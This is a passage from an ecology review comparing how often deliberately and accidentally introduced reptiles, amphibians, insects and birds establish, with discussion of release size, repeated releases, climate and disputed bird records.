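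The ranking of the routes is only a rough guide, because the routes differ in species and destination as well as intention. Pest-control releases were almost all of frogs and toads, whereas many repeat introductions of sliders lower the pet trade's success rate. Pets dominated introductions to continents, where only 12% of all introductions succeeded, compared with 35% on islands. Pest-control, food and nursery introductions made up a larger share of the total on small islands than on continents.

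Species kept as pets can also establish fairly often where the climate suits them. In Florida, almost 85% of the 140 or more species introduced by 2010 came through the pet trade, according to *Turning Negatives into Positives for Pet Trading and Keeping*. A 2018 review, *A taxonomically and geographically constrained information base limits non-native reptile and amphibian risk assessment*, gives an establishment rate of 33% for reptiles and amphibians introduced to the state, about three times what the tens rule predicts.

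### Does intention matter for reptiles?

Mahoney and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of intention from some of these other differences. Like Blackburn and Duncan's model for birds, it accounts for differences between species, larger groups and regions. It estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of establishing.

Their first version covered 736 records and included three factors: whether the introduction was intentional, how many introductions there had been, and how long ago the first one was. The coefficient for intentional introduction was 0.72. Coefficients in this kind of model are logarithms of odds ratios, so intentional introductions had about twice the odds of success (*e*^0.72 ≈ 2.05). If an unintentional introduction had a 50% chance of success, a comparable intentional one would have a 67% chance.

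The estimate is very uncertain, however. Its 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 1.52, or odds ratios from 0.92 to about 4.6, so the data are compatible with both a large advantage and none. When Mahoney and colleagues added factors such as latitude, body size and diet, the coefficient fell to 0.63, an odds ratio of about 1.9, and the interval still included no effect.

The number of introductions had a much clearer effect than intention, partly because repeated attempts give a species more chances. In the fuller model, doubling the number of introductions roughly doubled the odds of establishment, about the same as the best estimate for the effect of intention. Van Wilgen and Richardson (2012), in *The roles of climate, phylogenetic relatedness, introduction effort, and reproductive traits*, likewise found that introduction effort was the factor most strongly associated with establishment in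 California and Florida.

Extra time seems to have mattered less. Species introduced earlier did better overall, but this effect almost disappeared when Mahoney and colleagues left out ten introductions that were more than 500 years old.

Two features of the data make the result for intention hard to interpret. First, Mahoney and colleagues coded a species as intentionally introduced to a place if any of its introductions there was intentional. Suppose somebody released a few lizards that soon died, and others of the same species later arrived in cargo and bred. The species would be recorded as a successful intentional introduction, although the deliberate release had failed.

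The second is the treatment of pets. Kraus counts the pet trade as an intentional route even when an animal escapes, because somebody chose to import it. Mahoney and colleagues classed pets as unintentional, following an earlier study of frogs and toads. Their coefficient therefore compares releases for pest control, food and similar purposes with a mixture of pets and stowaways. Since pets had one of the lower success rates in Kraus's ranking, moving them to the deliberate group would probably shrink that group's advantage.

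### Frogs and toads

The earlier study, *Introduction pathway and climate trump ecology and life history* (Rago, While and Uller, 2012), found stronger evidence that intention matters. The researchers analysed up to 408 records from Kraus's database, each again covering one species in one place. They used 14 climate variables to measure how closely each place matched the species' native range. They also included distance from the native range, whether the place was an island, and traits such as body size and number of eggs.

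Rago and colleagues compared models with many combinations of these factors. Only climate match and whether the introduction was intentional appeared in all of the best models. Intentional introductions succeeded most often, followed by those of unknown purpose and then unintentional ones. Introductions to islands also succeeded more often, but the species' own traits made little difference. The place of introduction accounted for much of the remaining variation, as it did for birds.

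Intention may matter more clearly for frogs and toads than for reptiles because organised programmes released more of them. Intentional frog and toad introductions include nearly all the pest-control programmes and many attempts to establish a food supply, while reptile owners more often acted alone. Rago and colleagues' result may therefore reflect the advantages of an organised programme more than those of deliberate release in general.

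Rago and colleagues used whether an introduction was deliberate partly as a stand-in for details missing from the records. People who release frogs on purpose usually release more of them, more often and at a better time of year, and may put them straight into a suitable breeding pond. The analysis cannot separate the effects of these advantages from one another. Including the recorded number of introductions did not improve its predictions, but Rago and colleagues think this may be because the records were so incomplete. Accidental arrivals that failed are especially likely to be missing, so the true advantage of deliberate introductions could be larger.

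### The cane toad and the brown tree snake

The cane toad, a large poisonous toad from tropical America, shows how successful organised releases can be. Sugar growers wanted it to eat the beetles that damaged their cane. Kraus's alphabetical list of its introductions, from American Samoa to the Solomon Islands, includes 18 places where people released it for pest control. It established in 17, all except Cuba.

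People took cane toads from Barbados to Puerto Rico in 1920. In 1932 the biologist Raquel Dexter presented research showing that the toads in Puerto Rico ate mostly beetles. Her research encouraged people to import the toads to Queensland, and Kraus counts 14 separate releases in Australia between 1935 and 1937. The toads established but did not solve the beetle problem, because they stay on the ground and could not reach the Australian cane beetles. The toads also poisoned native predators that tried to eat them.

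Organised release cannot fully explain the cane toad's success, since other toads released against pests established less often. American, South American, western, Asiatic and guttural toads together established in four of the seven places where people tried them for this purpose. Cane toads have also established without a programme, after arriving accidentally in cargo on the Caribbean islands of Carriacou in 1998 and Mustique in 2003. They are known to have reached New Zealand in cargo four times but did not establish, which may be partly because the climate is much cooler than in their native range.

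The brown tree snake, the best-known accidental arrival in the group, reached the Pacific island of Guam as a stowaway and wiped out its native birds, as Reed and Krysko (2014) note in *Invasive and introduced reptiles and amphibians*. The snake has also damaged agriculture and the power supply. But nobody knows how many brown tree snakes died in cargo on the way to other islands, so there is no success rate to compare with the toad's 17 out of 18.

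The two cases also cannot show whether deliberate or accidental introductions do more harm. They are famous because they went so badly, and Kraus found documented ecological effects for only 23 of the 315 species known to have established by 2005.

### Pet pythons and flowerpot snakes

Other snakes provide a better comparison because Kraus counted failed introductions as well as successful ones. Pythons and boas are popular pets, while the Brahminy blind snake, a tiny burrowing species also called the flowerpot snake, travels unnoticed in the soil of nursery plants.

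| Snake family | Introductions | Established populations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythons | 86 | 1 | 1% |
| Boas | 84 | 3 | 4% |
| Blind snakes | 81 | 71 | 88% |

All 71 blind snake populations are Brahminy blind snakes. The species is all female and reproduces without mating, so a single snake in a flowerpot can start a population, whereas an escaped python usually has to find a mate. Mahoney and colleagues found that reptiles that always reproduce without mating succeeded in 91% of cases, compared with 54% for reptiles overall, although much of the evidence comes from this one species.

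The contrast is probably exaggerated, because people notice and report an escaped python at once, while a blind snake that dies in its plant pot goes unrecorded. Repeated escapes of pythons in the same place also lower their establishment rate, as with the sliders. Even so, the blind snake, which people moved by accident, has clearly established at a higher rate than two groups of snakes that people bought and kept.

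The same thing happened in South Africa. Kopij (2026), in *Herping the African Continent*, reports that people there have imported more than 300 reptile and amphibian species as pets, but almost none of the released animals established. Up to 2011, the Brahminy blind snake was the only foreign reptile recorded as established in the country. Kopij suggests that most escaped pets fail to establish because too few get out.

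## Insects released for pest control and insects that arrive in cargo

The record of organised pest-control releases is much larger for insects than for frogs and toads. Since the late nineteenth century, entomologists have released insects thousands of times to attack foreign pests and weeds, a practice called classical biological control. Border inspectors also record the insects they find in cargo, which provides evidence about accidental arrivals, although this evidence is harder to interpret.

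### How people choose and release an insect

A pest often does well in a new country partly because its natural enemies did not come with it. Entomologists therefore go to the region it came from and look for insects that attack it. They take the most promising ones to a quarantine laboratory and offer them other species to find out whether they would also eat harmless insects, native plants or crops. Not every country requires these tests before release. Staff then breed the insect in large numbers, release it where the pest is common, and return in later years to see whether it has survived.

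The usual agents against insect pests are parasitoids, mostly small wasps and flies whose larvae develop on or inside another insect and kill it. As Jarrett and Szűcs (2022) explain in *Traits across trophic levels interact to influence parasitoid establishment*, most agents evolved alongside the pest, and people choose them mainly for their diet and their potential to control it. Whereas the acclimatisation societies knew only roughly what their songbirds would eat, the people running a biological control programme know exactly what their insect needs and can release it where that is plentiful.

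Not all releases have been this careful. The first recorded agent against a weed was a cochineal insect brought from Brazil to India by mistake in 1795, for making dye. People moved it to southern India in 1836 to control a prickly pear cactus (Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues, 2018, *Biological control of weeds*). In the 1950s and 1960s, many programmes against insect pests were small and poorly funded, and some released almost any natural enemy they could get. Researchers studied the insects more thoroughly from the 1970s onwards.

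### Success rates against pests and weeds

The National Academies' 10% figure for introduced insects in general comes from the same 1996 paper as the tens rule, so it may be based on that rule rather than on a separate count of insects.

Later data closely match their 33% for biological control agents. BIOCAT, a database kept by the agricultural research organisation CABI, lists 6,158 introductions of insects against insect pests up to 2010, of which 2,007 (32.6%) established. The database counts a species once for each country and year in which people began releasing it, however many batches they released. It is still the main global record, but *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* warns that it is unreliable for the last decade or two.

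Insects released against weeds establish much more often. Schwarzländer and colleagues analysed a world catalogue of 1,555 releases up to 2012, of which 63% established. The catalogue includes mites, nematodes and fungi, but the figure for insects alone is 62%.

| Group | Counted by | Number | Established | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects against insect pests, worldwide | Release | 6,158 | 2,007 | 33% |
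| Insects against weeds, worldwide | Release | 1,471 | 918 | 62% |
| Parasitoids against insect pests, North America, 1985–2018 | Species | 132 | 71 | 54% |
| Natural enemies against pests, Latin America | Species | 387 | 128 | 33% |

Some of the gap between pests and weeds may come from record-keeping. BIOCAT's total includes only releases with a report of permanent establishment, so every release with an unknown outcome counts as a failure. For example, about 30% of the agents that various countries released against leaf miners, flies that damage vegetables, have unknown outcomes. But researchers are probably more likely to publish their successes, which would raise the rate.

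There may also be a biological reason. A weed stays where it is, and a large stand can feed a small colony of beetles for years, whereas a parasitoid has to find hosts that move about and whose numbers rise and fall. This is only a plausible explanation, but it fits how steady the rate for weeds has been, at between 54% and 77% in every decade since 1900.

An insect can establish without controlling the pest. One in three releases against insect pests led to establishment, but only 620 of all the releases, about 10%, led to satisfactory control.

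### Why most releases against pests fail

The 33% is an average over more than a century of releases, including the hasty ones of the 1950s and 1960s. The rate rose steadily from the 1950s, and in the 1990s more than half of the new introductions established. Better research is a likely cause. But countries also reused agents that had already worked elsewhere, which would raise the rate even if nobody had learned anything new about choosing them.

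An insect that eats only one pest will starve where it can't find it, but most of the evidence suggests that a narrow diet doesn't make an insect a poor coloniser where its food is plentiful. In Jarrett and Szűcs's data, specialised parasitoids were slightly more likely to establish than generalists, though the effect was weak. An earlier study by Rossinelli and Bacher found a strong effect in the same direction. Parasitoids with broad diets did better when the pest also ate many kinds of plant. Agents released against weeds are also specialists, and they establish almost twice as often as agents released against insects.

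Timing is more of a problem for parasitoids because most attack their host at one stage of its life. Of 96 species that Jarrett and Szűcs could classify, 67 attack larvae or nymphs (the young of insects such as aphids) and 20 attack eggs. An egg parasitoid released after the eggs have hatched has nothing to breed on. Parasitoids were also more likely to establish when the pest had arrived recently. Jarrett and Szűcs had predicted this, reasoning that a pest gathers other enemies over time and a newly released parasitoid must compete with them.

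An insect with plenty of food can still fail to establish because of the climate. Pest-control programmes therefore sometimes import the same species from several countries, hoping that one strain will suit the new climate better.

Even in a suitable place, a small group can die out by bad luck. In an example from the National Academies, each animal has a 20% chance of surviving to breed. The chance that all of them die before breeding in any one year is 11% for a group of 10 and below 0.002% for a group of 50.

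Small groups may also fail because the insects cannot find one another. When animals survive or breed less well because too few others are nearby, biologists call this an Allee effect. Parasitoid wasps are especially prone to it. An unmated female can still lay eggs, but in many species they all hatch as males, so each failure to mate makes females scarcer in the next generation. According to the National Academies, Hopper and Roush concluded from modelling in a 1993 study that the Allee effect limited parasitoid establishment more than bad weather or a lack of genetic variation did.

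In simulations by the ecologist Fritzi Grevstad, releasing a fixed supply of insects all at once worked best when there was an Allee effect and the environment was fairly constant. Dividing the supply into many small releases worked better when conditions varied a lot, presumably because at least one group was likely to avoid the worst of them.

Rearing insects in captivity can also weaken them, as it seems to have weakened game-farm quail. People have introduced at least 11 parasitoid species to Asian countries to control a caterpillar that eats coconut leaves, and most failed to establish. *Ecology, invasion history and biodiversity-driven management of the coconut black-headed caterpillar* attributes some of these failures to long periods in the laboratory, during which the wasps lost genetic diversity or the ability to search for hosts.

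### Field evidence on release size

A common guideline is to release at least 1,000 parasitoids. *Biocontrol of Invasive Conical Snails by the Parasitoid Fly Sarcophaga villeneuveana* describes a case that seems to support it. Between 2000 and 2004, staff released the fly several times in the south of Australia's Yorke Peninsula, where it established and spread at least 34 kilometres. In the north they released about 200 flies per site, only once, and surveyors did not find the fly there 20 years later. But the north also had fewer snails for the fly to attack, so the small releases may not be why surveyors found none.

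An experiment can avoid this problem by releasing different numbers of the same insect at comparable sites. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* (Vercken, Vincent and colleagues, 2013) cites several field studies in which larger founding groups were more likely to establish. One of the most informative is a New Zealand experiment that Jane Memmott and colleagues published in 2005.

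The researchers were introducing a psyllid, a tiny sap-sucking insect, to control the shrub broom. Along a 135-kilometre line, they made ten releases each of 2, 4, 10, 30 and 90 psyllids, and five releases of 270. Six years later, psyllids were living at 22 of the 55 sites (40%). Larger releases were significantly more likely to establish, but release size mattered only in the first year. A colony that survived that year had a 96% chance of lasting, provided that nobody destroyed the site. Some colonies that began with two or four psyllids were still there after five years.

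This is good evidence that the number of insects released in itself affects establishment, because the species, handling and region were the same throughout. It also suggests that a handful of insects in a crate could occasionally found a population. The experiment is less informative about where a threshold such as 1,000 should lie, since psyllids and parasitoids find food and mates differently. *The role of propagule pressure in experimental bark beetle invasions* (Chase, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) notes that Allee effects are generally difficult to measure in the field.

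### Ants and beetles found at ports

Many insects travel by accident. Scion's *Have insect, will travel* reports that inspectors in nine regions of the world identified 8,716 species in 1.9 million interceptions over 25 years. An interception is the discovery of an organism during an inspection of cargo, baggage or mail.

*The role of opportunity in the unintentional introduction of nonnative ants* (Suarez, Holway and Ward, 2005) examines ants that American inspectors collected between 1927 and 1985, mostly from tropical plants. The specimens went to the Smithsonian's natural history museum, where few were identified until Suarez and Ward spent years sorting them into 232 species. Of these, 28 (12%) are now established in the United States as foreign species, according to the University of Illinois' *Give a visiting ant a nice place to stay*.

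That is close to the 10% of the tens rule. Species that inspectors had found more often were more likely to have established, but so were species that nest in the ground. Of the 156 species whose nesting habits were known, slightly more than half nested in trees. Only four of these tree-nesting species established, and those four probably succeeded because they did not depend on particular kinds of tree. The museum had only 394 records for the 232 species, an average of fewer than two each, so many of the ants may have had very few chances to establish.

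The rate was higher in New Zealand, where Lester (2005) found that 17 of 66 intercepted ant species (26%) had established and 43 had failed. People had occasionally found nests of the other six, but these species never settled permanently. The three groups differed only in how often inspectors had intercepted them and how cold it was at the highest latitude where they lived. Climate and the number of arrivals therefore seem to matter for accidental introductions as well as planned ones.

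*Recurrent bridgehead effects accelerate global alien ant spread* (Bertelsmeier, Ollier and colleagues, 2018) later analysed 4,533 interceptions in the two countries. It included only ants that had already established somewhere outside their native range. Again, the more often inspectors in a country intercepted a species, the more likely it was to have established there.

About 76% of the American interceptions of these ants and 88% of the New Zealand ones came from countries where the species was not native. Once an ant has established in a busy trading country, ships and aircraft can carry it onwards. Accidental arrivals can therefore include many species that have already established outside their native range, much as a biological control programme may choose an agent that has worked elsewhere. This also makes the link between interceptions and establishment harder to interpret, because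 frequent arrival helps a species to establish, but a species that establishes easily will also live in more places and get into more cargo.

*Predicting how altering propagule pressure changes establishment rates* (Brockerhoff, Kimberley and colleagues, 2014) used 13,828 interceptions of 444 species of bark beetle and longhorned beetle, and found that establishment did not rise in proportion to arrivals. Treatments such as heating or fumigating wood must therefore be highly effective to reduce future invasions by much. If a beetle arrives so often that it is almost certain to establish, halving the number of arrivals may only delay its establishment.

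### Insects that inspectors miss

Inspectors usually destroy the insects they intercept, so interceptions are useful only as a sign of how many others of the same species got through. The 12% for American ants is therefore not quite an establishment rate. Some of the 204 species counted as failures may never have got past the inspectors, and other species may have established without ever appearing in the museum's collection.

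The second problem can be large. Nahrung and Carnegie (2021), in *Border interceptions of forest insects established in Australia*, examined 11 forest insects that established in Australia between 2003 and 2016. Inspectors intercepted only four of them in those years. They intercepted one, a wood-boring beetle, 179 times, but it may have been in the country well before its official date of establishment. They had found the other three only twice in total before people discovered them living in Australia. Among established forest insects, the first 50 species to establish accounted for 85% of interceptions, and the latest 50 for 6%.

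The ratio of established to intercepted insect species is not an establishment rate, because many of the established species may never have been intercepted. *Global flows of insect transport and establishment* covers eight parts of the world and lists 2,076 established species and 8,199 intercepted ones, a ratio of 25%. For the groups that BioHeritage's *Collating international pest data to protect Aotearoa's biodiversity* describes, inspectors had intercepted just over 40% of the species that had established somewhere abroad.

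The closest comparison between planned and accidental introductions counts species in both groups. In North America, 71 of the 132 released parasitoids established, compared with 28 of the 232 ants intercepted in the United States. The odds ratio is about 8.5, much higher than for plants or reptiles. Intention cannot explain all of this difference, because many of the ants were tropical, inspectors killed the ones they found, and a stray worker ant generally cannot start a colony, whereas programmes release parasitoids that can breed.

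Parasitoids also travel by accident, so it would be better to compare released parasitoids with those. In New Zealand, ants made up about 84% of intercepted Hymenoptera (the order of ants, bees and wasps) between 1955 and 1982, but only 9% of the established foreign species. *Poles Apart* reports the opposite pattern for several families of tiny parasitoid wasps, which inspectors rarely found but which were well represented among the established species, even after the researchers excluded deliberate releases. Three of those families accounted for 65 of the 132 parasitoids in the North American data. The kinds of insects that programmes breed and release have therefore also established without that help, but nobody knows how many arrived and died.

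## How large the gap is and what produces it

Plants, reptiles and insects establish more often when people introduce them on purpose, and fish establish more often when people want a wild population than when people only farm them. Odds ratios put these comparisons on one scale. The last column of the table applies each ratio to the tens rule's 10% chance of establishing. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, so an odds ratio of 1.8 raises them to 1.8 to 9, a chance of 17%.

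| Group | Comparison | Success rates | Odds ratio | A 10% rate would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, Czech Republic | All deliberate routes against all accidental routes | 28% and 18% | 1.8 | 17% |
| Reptiles, worldwide | Intentional against unintentional, with pets counted as unintentional | Estimated with a statistical model | About 2.0 | 18% |
| Freshwater fish, worldwide | Wild population wanted against not wanted, nearly all imported on purpose | 76% and 57% | 2.4 | 21% |
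| Insects | Selected control agents against introduced insects in general | 33% and 10% | 4.4 | 33% |

The plant figures, from Pyšek and colleagues, give the most direct comparison. The reptile ratio, from Mahoney and colleagues, is very uncertain. The fish figures, from Ruesink, compare two kinds of deliberate introduction. The insect figures, from the National Academies, give the largest but least reliable ratio, since their 10% may come from the tens rule itself.

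Even the largest of these ratios would raise a 10% rate only to 33%. Raising it to 50%, the usual rate for vertebrates, would take an odds ratio of 9. Only the comparison between released parasitoids and intercepted ants comes close, at 8.5, and intention can't explain all of that difference.

If 50% of deliberately introduced vertebrates establish, and intention doubles the odds, then about 33% of comparable accidental arrivals should establish. That is still more than three times the tens rule's 10%. Most of the difference between 10% and 50% must therefore have other causes, such as the kinds of animals introduced, the places people took them, and failures that nobody recorded.

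If intention affects whether an introduced species establishes, it must do so through what people do differently when they want the introduction to work. They can choose a suitable species, release more animals, look after them, and try again after a failure.

### Choice of species

People tend to pick species that breed well. *Human activities favour prolific life histories in both traded and introduced vertebrates* (Street, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2023) compared mammals, reptiles and amphibians in the American live animal trade with species outside it. Traded species bred for longer and tended to have traits that allow fast reproduction, such as large litters in mammals and large, frequent clutches in reptiles.

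Street and colleagues then compared the traded species that people had introduced somewhere, by release or escape, with the other traded species. In their sample, 134 of the 312 traded mammals and 141 of the 285 traded reptiles had been introduced. The introduced species were even more prolific than the other traded ones. Frequently traded mammals and reptiles were more likely to be introduced, but trade frequency explained little of the difference in how prolific the two groups were.

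Businesses that breed animals in captivity make more money from species that multiply quickly, so they have a reason to sell them. A long-lived animal gives its owner more time to tire of it and release it, and an animal that keeps producing young creates more chances for an escape. Fast-breeding mammals, reptiles and amphibians are also more likely to establish in the wild, so trade tends to select species that establish well, even when nobody intends them to.

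Pets are a partial exception. They have long breeding lives but do not breed especially fast, probably because collectors like rare species and rare species tend to breed slowly. This may be one reason the pet trade had one of the lower success rates in Kraus's database of reptiles and amphibians.

Breeding rate may matter more than the number of animals released. Moulton and Cropper cite a population model of bird introductions by Cassey, Prowse and Blackburn, in which net reproductive rate was consistently the more important of the two. But fast breeding does not guarantee success, since Coturnix quail breed very fast and none of the American releases established. People can also choose species badly, as the poor record of game species shows.

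Accidental introductions also select for certain species. A weed that ripens with the crop gets into the seed sack, and an ant that has already colonised a busy trading country gets into more cargo. The choice of species therefore probably explains less of the gap between deliberate and accidental introductions than Street and colleagues' results might suggest.

The effect of a species' traits is hard to separate from the effect of the number of animals released, because species that breed well in captivity are cheap to release in large numbers. Forsyth and Duncan's *Propagule size and the relative success of exotic ungulate and bird introductions* examines 14 species of ungulates (hoofed mammals) that people introduced to New Zealand between about 1851 and 1926. The 11 species that succeeded had shorter maximum lifespans than the three that failed, but people had also released more of them.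 Forsyth and Duncan therefore compared separate introductions of the same species. In the six species that had both successes and failures, the successful introductions always involved at least as many animals as the failed ones. A species' traits can't explain this difference, because each comparison was within a single species.

### Numbers released

A simple formula shows why numbers should matter. Duncan (2016), in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, starts from the probability *p* that a single founder leaves a surviving line of descendants. The probability that its line dies out is 1 − *p*. If each founder's fate is independent of the others', the probability that all *N* lines die out is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The population establishes if at least one line survives, so the probability of establishment is

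*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 0.02, 10 founders have an 18% chance of establishing a population, 50 have a 64% chance, 100 have 87% and 200 have 98%. Increasing the number of founders from 100 to 200 therefore adds much less to the chance of establishment than the first 100 do.

The formula leaves out two complications. Where there is an Allee effect, *p* is lower when *N* is small, so the chance of success stays low until the group reaches a certain size and then rises steeply. If a drought or a cold spring can kill every founder at once, their fates are not independent, and extra founders help less than the formula predicts.

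The meta-analysis *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) statistically combined 96 tests of whether larger introductions succeed more often, taken from 56 usable studies found in a search of about 3,000 papers. On average, larger introductions do succeed more often, and the combined effect corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Cassey and colleagues found no sign that researchers had held back negative results.

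The clearest evidence comes from 11 of the studies, in which researchers set up populations with different numbers of founders and tracked which survived. A tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of success by about 11, with a 95% interval of 7.0 to 18.5. If ten founders had a 20% chance, 100 would have about a 73% chance. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 founders, and by 100 the average success rate was close to its maximum.

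This helps to explain why American game departments gained so little from releasing birds by the thousand. Studies also found a weaker effect of release size when it varied by thousands than when it varied by tens. The effect was smaller in plants than in animals, perhaps because many plants can spread without seed or a partner. It was also smaller in analyses that included other factors, so some of the apparent effect of release size may be due to traits such as fecundity. However, adding any related factor to a model tends to shrink the estimated effects of the others.

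A hundred founders are not always enough. Duncan analysed releases of two dung beetle species in Australia, where government scientists wanted them to break up cattle dung. One, *Onitis alexis*, established at 46 of 98 sites after releases of 60 to 2,000 beetles, and Duncan estimated its average *p* at 0.0019. At that value, the simple formula gives 100 beetles a 17% chance of establishing, and about 365 would be needed for an even chance. Cassey and colleagues' figure of 100 is best read as an average for experiments, where researchers generally put founders somewhere they could live.

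The experiments also suggest that the number of founders alone could account for the odds ratios in the table. If a tenfold increase in founders multiplies the odds of establishment by 11, doubling the founders roughly doubles the odds. A deliberate release would need only about twice as many founders as an accidental arrival to produce the ratios for plants, reptiles and fish, and about four times as many to produce the ratio for insects.

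Many deliberate releases must have exceeded accidental arrivals in size by far more than that. A programme that releases 500 wasps has a hundred times as many founders as a crate with five in it, so the gap may be surprisingly small. The number of founders probably matters less in the field than in the laboratory, and accidental arrivals may happen more often than people notice. Unrecorded failures could also make the success rate of accidental arrivals look higher than it is.

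### Repeated releases

Releasing 20 animals a year for five years introduces more animals than releasing 20 once, so researchers have to keep the total the same to find out whether repetition itself helps a species establish.

In *Parsing propagule pressure* (2018), Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues set up 842 populations of red flour beetles in small plastic boxes. Each population received 20 beetles in total, either all at once, ten in each of the first two generations, five in each of the first four, or four in each of the first five. The boxes contained a difficult new food, almost entirely corn flour, on which the researchers expected a population to grow by about 20% per generation. On the beetles' usual food, a population more than tripled per generation.

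After seven generations, about 98% of the populations with five introductions were alive, compared with about 80% of those with one or two. The number of introductions therefore mattered more than their size, partly because beetles introduced later could restart a population that had died out. This happened in 104 of the 602 populations that received more than one introduction, and three times in one of them. Food quality also varied at random between generations in half the treatments, but this made no clear difference to survival by the seventh generation.

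By the seventh generation, however, a population founded all at once had gone much longer without new beetles than one that was still receiving them in the fifth. Koontz and colleagues therefore also checked every population three generations after its last introduction. By then, 99% of the populations with five introductions were alive, but the difference from those with a single introduction was no longer statistically significant. Much of the advantage of repeated introductions may have come from delaying extinction.

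Other experiments cited by Koontz and colleagues differ on whether several small introductions work better than one large one. Pacific oysters were 65% more abundant after several small introductions than after one large one. A small freshwater crustacean, *Hemimysis anomala*, did better after one large introduction. In simulations of bird introductions, a single large release always worked best. Allee effects, which favour a single large release, can explain some of the difference in results.

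This hardly matters for most real introductions. People who repeat a release usually increase the total number released, so repetition usually brings both more founders and more chances to establish. Mahoney and colleagues could not separate the two effects in reptiles because they had no counts of the animals in each introduction.

### Why repetition has a ceiling

Trying again helps only if success is possible. Suppose a place has a 40% chance of suiting a species, each release in a suitable place has a 10% chance of success, and every release in an unsuitable place fails. The chance that at least one of *n* releases in the same place succeeds is 0.4 × (1 − 0.9^*n*).

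A single release has a 4% chance. Anyone who knew only that figure, and assumed that all releases were independent, would expect far too much from repetition:

| Releases in the same place | Chance of success with a 40% chance that the place is suitable | Chance if every release had an independent 4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 26% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 98% |

In the first case, no number of releases can raise the chance of establishment above 40%. Each failure also makes it less likely that the place is suitable. After ten failures, that probability has fallen from 40% to 19%, and the next release has only about a 2% chance of succeeding.

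Duncan's other dung beetle, *Onthophagus gazella*, shows a real ceiling of this kind. Its 293 releases ranged from 53 to 7,380 beetles, and 223 of them (76%) established. The number of beetles explained almost none of the variation, but temperature in the wettest three months of the year explained most of it:

| Average temperature in the wettest quarter | Releases | Established |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15°C | 37 | 0 |
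| 15–25°C | 84 | 51 |
| Above 25°C | 172 | 172 |

The releases were otherwise well planned. Staff reared the beetles in a laboratory, screened them for parasites and disease, and released them where there was plenty of dung. None of this helped at the cold sites, and at the warm ones even the smallest releases worked. The number of beetles released could make a difference only in a narrow range of temperatures in between.

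Many failed bird introductions are better explained by the place, or its combination with the species, than by a shortage of birds, because most of the species involved have established elsewhere. Seven songbirds that established in New Zealand failed at every American site where they were tried, and most of the federal programme's game birds failed everywhere in the continental United States. According to Moulton and Cropper, ring-necked pheasants failed in nine south-eastern states regardless of how many birds the states released.

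Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying invasion risk*, show that combining data from good and bad locations flattens the curve relating the number of individuals released to the chance of establishment. Large releases in bad locations fail just as small ones do, which lowers the success rate of large releases below what the simple formula predicts. They expect this flattening in most real data and conclude that unfavourable environments are often the major cause of failure.

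*Propagule pressure helps overcome adverse environmental conditions during population establishment* reports a similar result from a controlled experiment with fruit flies. The experiment varied the temperature, the number of founders and the number of introductions. Temperature had the largest effect, but extra flies could still help when conditions were poor. A population can sometimes establish in a poor location, and a location can be suitable one year and not the next, so the ceiling is rarely as sharp as in the calculation.

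People can avoid the ceiling by trying somewhere else, as they did with the fish they introduced to many countries. The chukars were all released in Minnesota, which was unsuitable for them.

### Care

Care is the hardest of the four causes to measure, because hardly anyone has recorded how well people treated the animals they released. The closest thing to a general test is Jeschke and Strayer's later analysis of the 2,362 species of freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to Europe or North America. They compared 20 possible influences on success, including hunting, body size, diet, and what they called "human affiliation". Human affiliates are domesticated animals, pets, and species such as the house sparrow that live around people without belonging to them.

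Propagule pressure and human affiliation most strongly influenced which species people introduced and which of those established and spread. Human affiliation still mattered after Jeschke and Strayer controlled for propagule pressure, so its effect was not only due to people releasing more of the animals they keep.

This is weaker evidence for care than it first appears, because some species that live with people, such as house sparrows, are not looked after by anyone. Species that live with people are used to farms and towns, which people have built almost everywhere they have taken animals, so these species are likely to find familiar habitat on arrival. Also, if pets escape more often than records show, some of the effect of the number of animals introduced will look like an effect of affiliation.

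Individual cases show that care can help a species establish. In July 1910, somebody released about a dozen canaries on Midway Atoll in the Pacific. People had removed the island's cats beforehand, and they kept feeders filled for years afterwards. The canaries raised about 60 young in their first breeding season, and the species is now common there. So few birds would normally have a poor chance of establishing. However, a couple on the island also kept caged canaries, and a few of those may have escaped.

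The canaries got help in the place where they had to survive. Care in captivity helps less reliably. It kept more songbirds alive on the voyage to New Zealand, but game farms raised quail that could not cope in open fields. Czech garden plants get far more attention than plants that people put straight into the wild, yet the garden plants that escaped established less often. Gardeners mostly help a plant live in the garden, and its seedlings still have to survive outside.

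### The dispute over bird records

Much of the early evidence that numbers matter came from birds released in New Zealand, and Moulton and Cropper have spent years disputing it. Their first objection is that a large total can be a result of success instead of its cause. Suppose a society releases 20 skylarks, the birds breed, and its members then release another 200 caught locally. The records will show a success with 220 birds. If 20 robins die out and the society gives up, the records will show a failure with 20. Anyone comparing the totals will conclude that the skylarks succeeded because there were more of them, although the first 20 were enough.

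In *A reassessment of the role of propagule pressure* (2011), Moulton, Cropper and Avery argued that many New Zealand releases took place after the species had already established, and they doubted that the records were reliable. Blackburn, Prowse and Lockwood defended the original conclusion in *Passerine introductions to New Zealand support a positive effect of propagule pressure* (2011).

Two years later, Blackburn's group tested the objection that early success had led the societies to release more birds. They worked out six predictions that should hold if the objection were right, and all six were false for New Zealand's songbirds. This is good evidence that the objection does not explain the whole pattern, though it doesn't show that every bird in the totals was needed.

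Critics of the data's reliability partly relied on supposedly new records of birds shipped from Europe to New Zealand, which they cited as proof that the older data were incomplete. Pipek et al. checked these records and traced later releases to birds caught within New Zealand, which answers the claim that researchers had missed a series of imports. But the finding also supports Moulton and Cropper's first objection, because the birds must already have been breeding in New Zealand for people to catch them there.

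In 2019 Moulton and Cropper analysed 832 records of bird introductions from around the world. They expected numbers to matter most in very small releases, but found no trend among releases of two to ten birds. Nor was the success rate for those releases significantly different from the rate for releases of 11 to 100. Adding up the outcomes that they list for larger releases gives a fuller picture:

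| Birds released | Records | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 227 | 64 | 28% |
| 11–100 | 308 | 105 | 34% |
| 101–1,000 | 202 | 104 | 51% |
| More than 1,000 | 95 | 38 | 40% |

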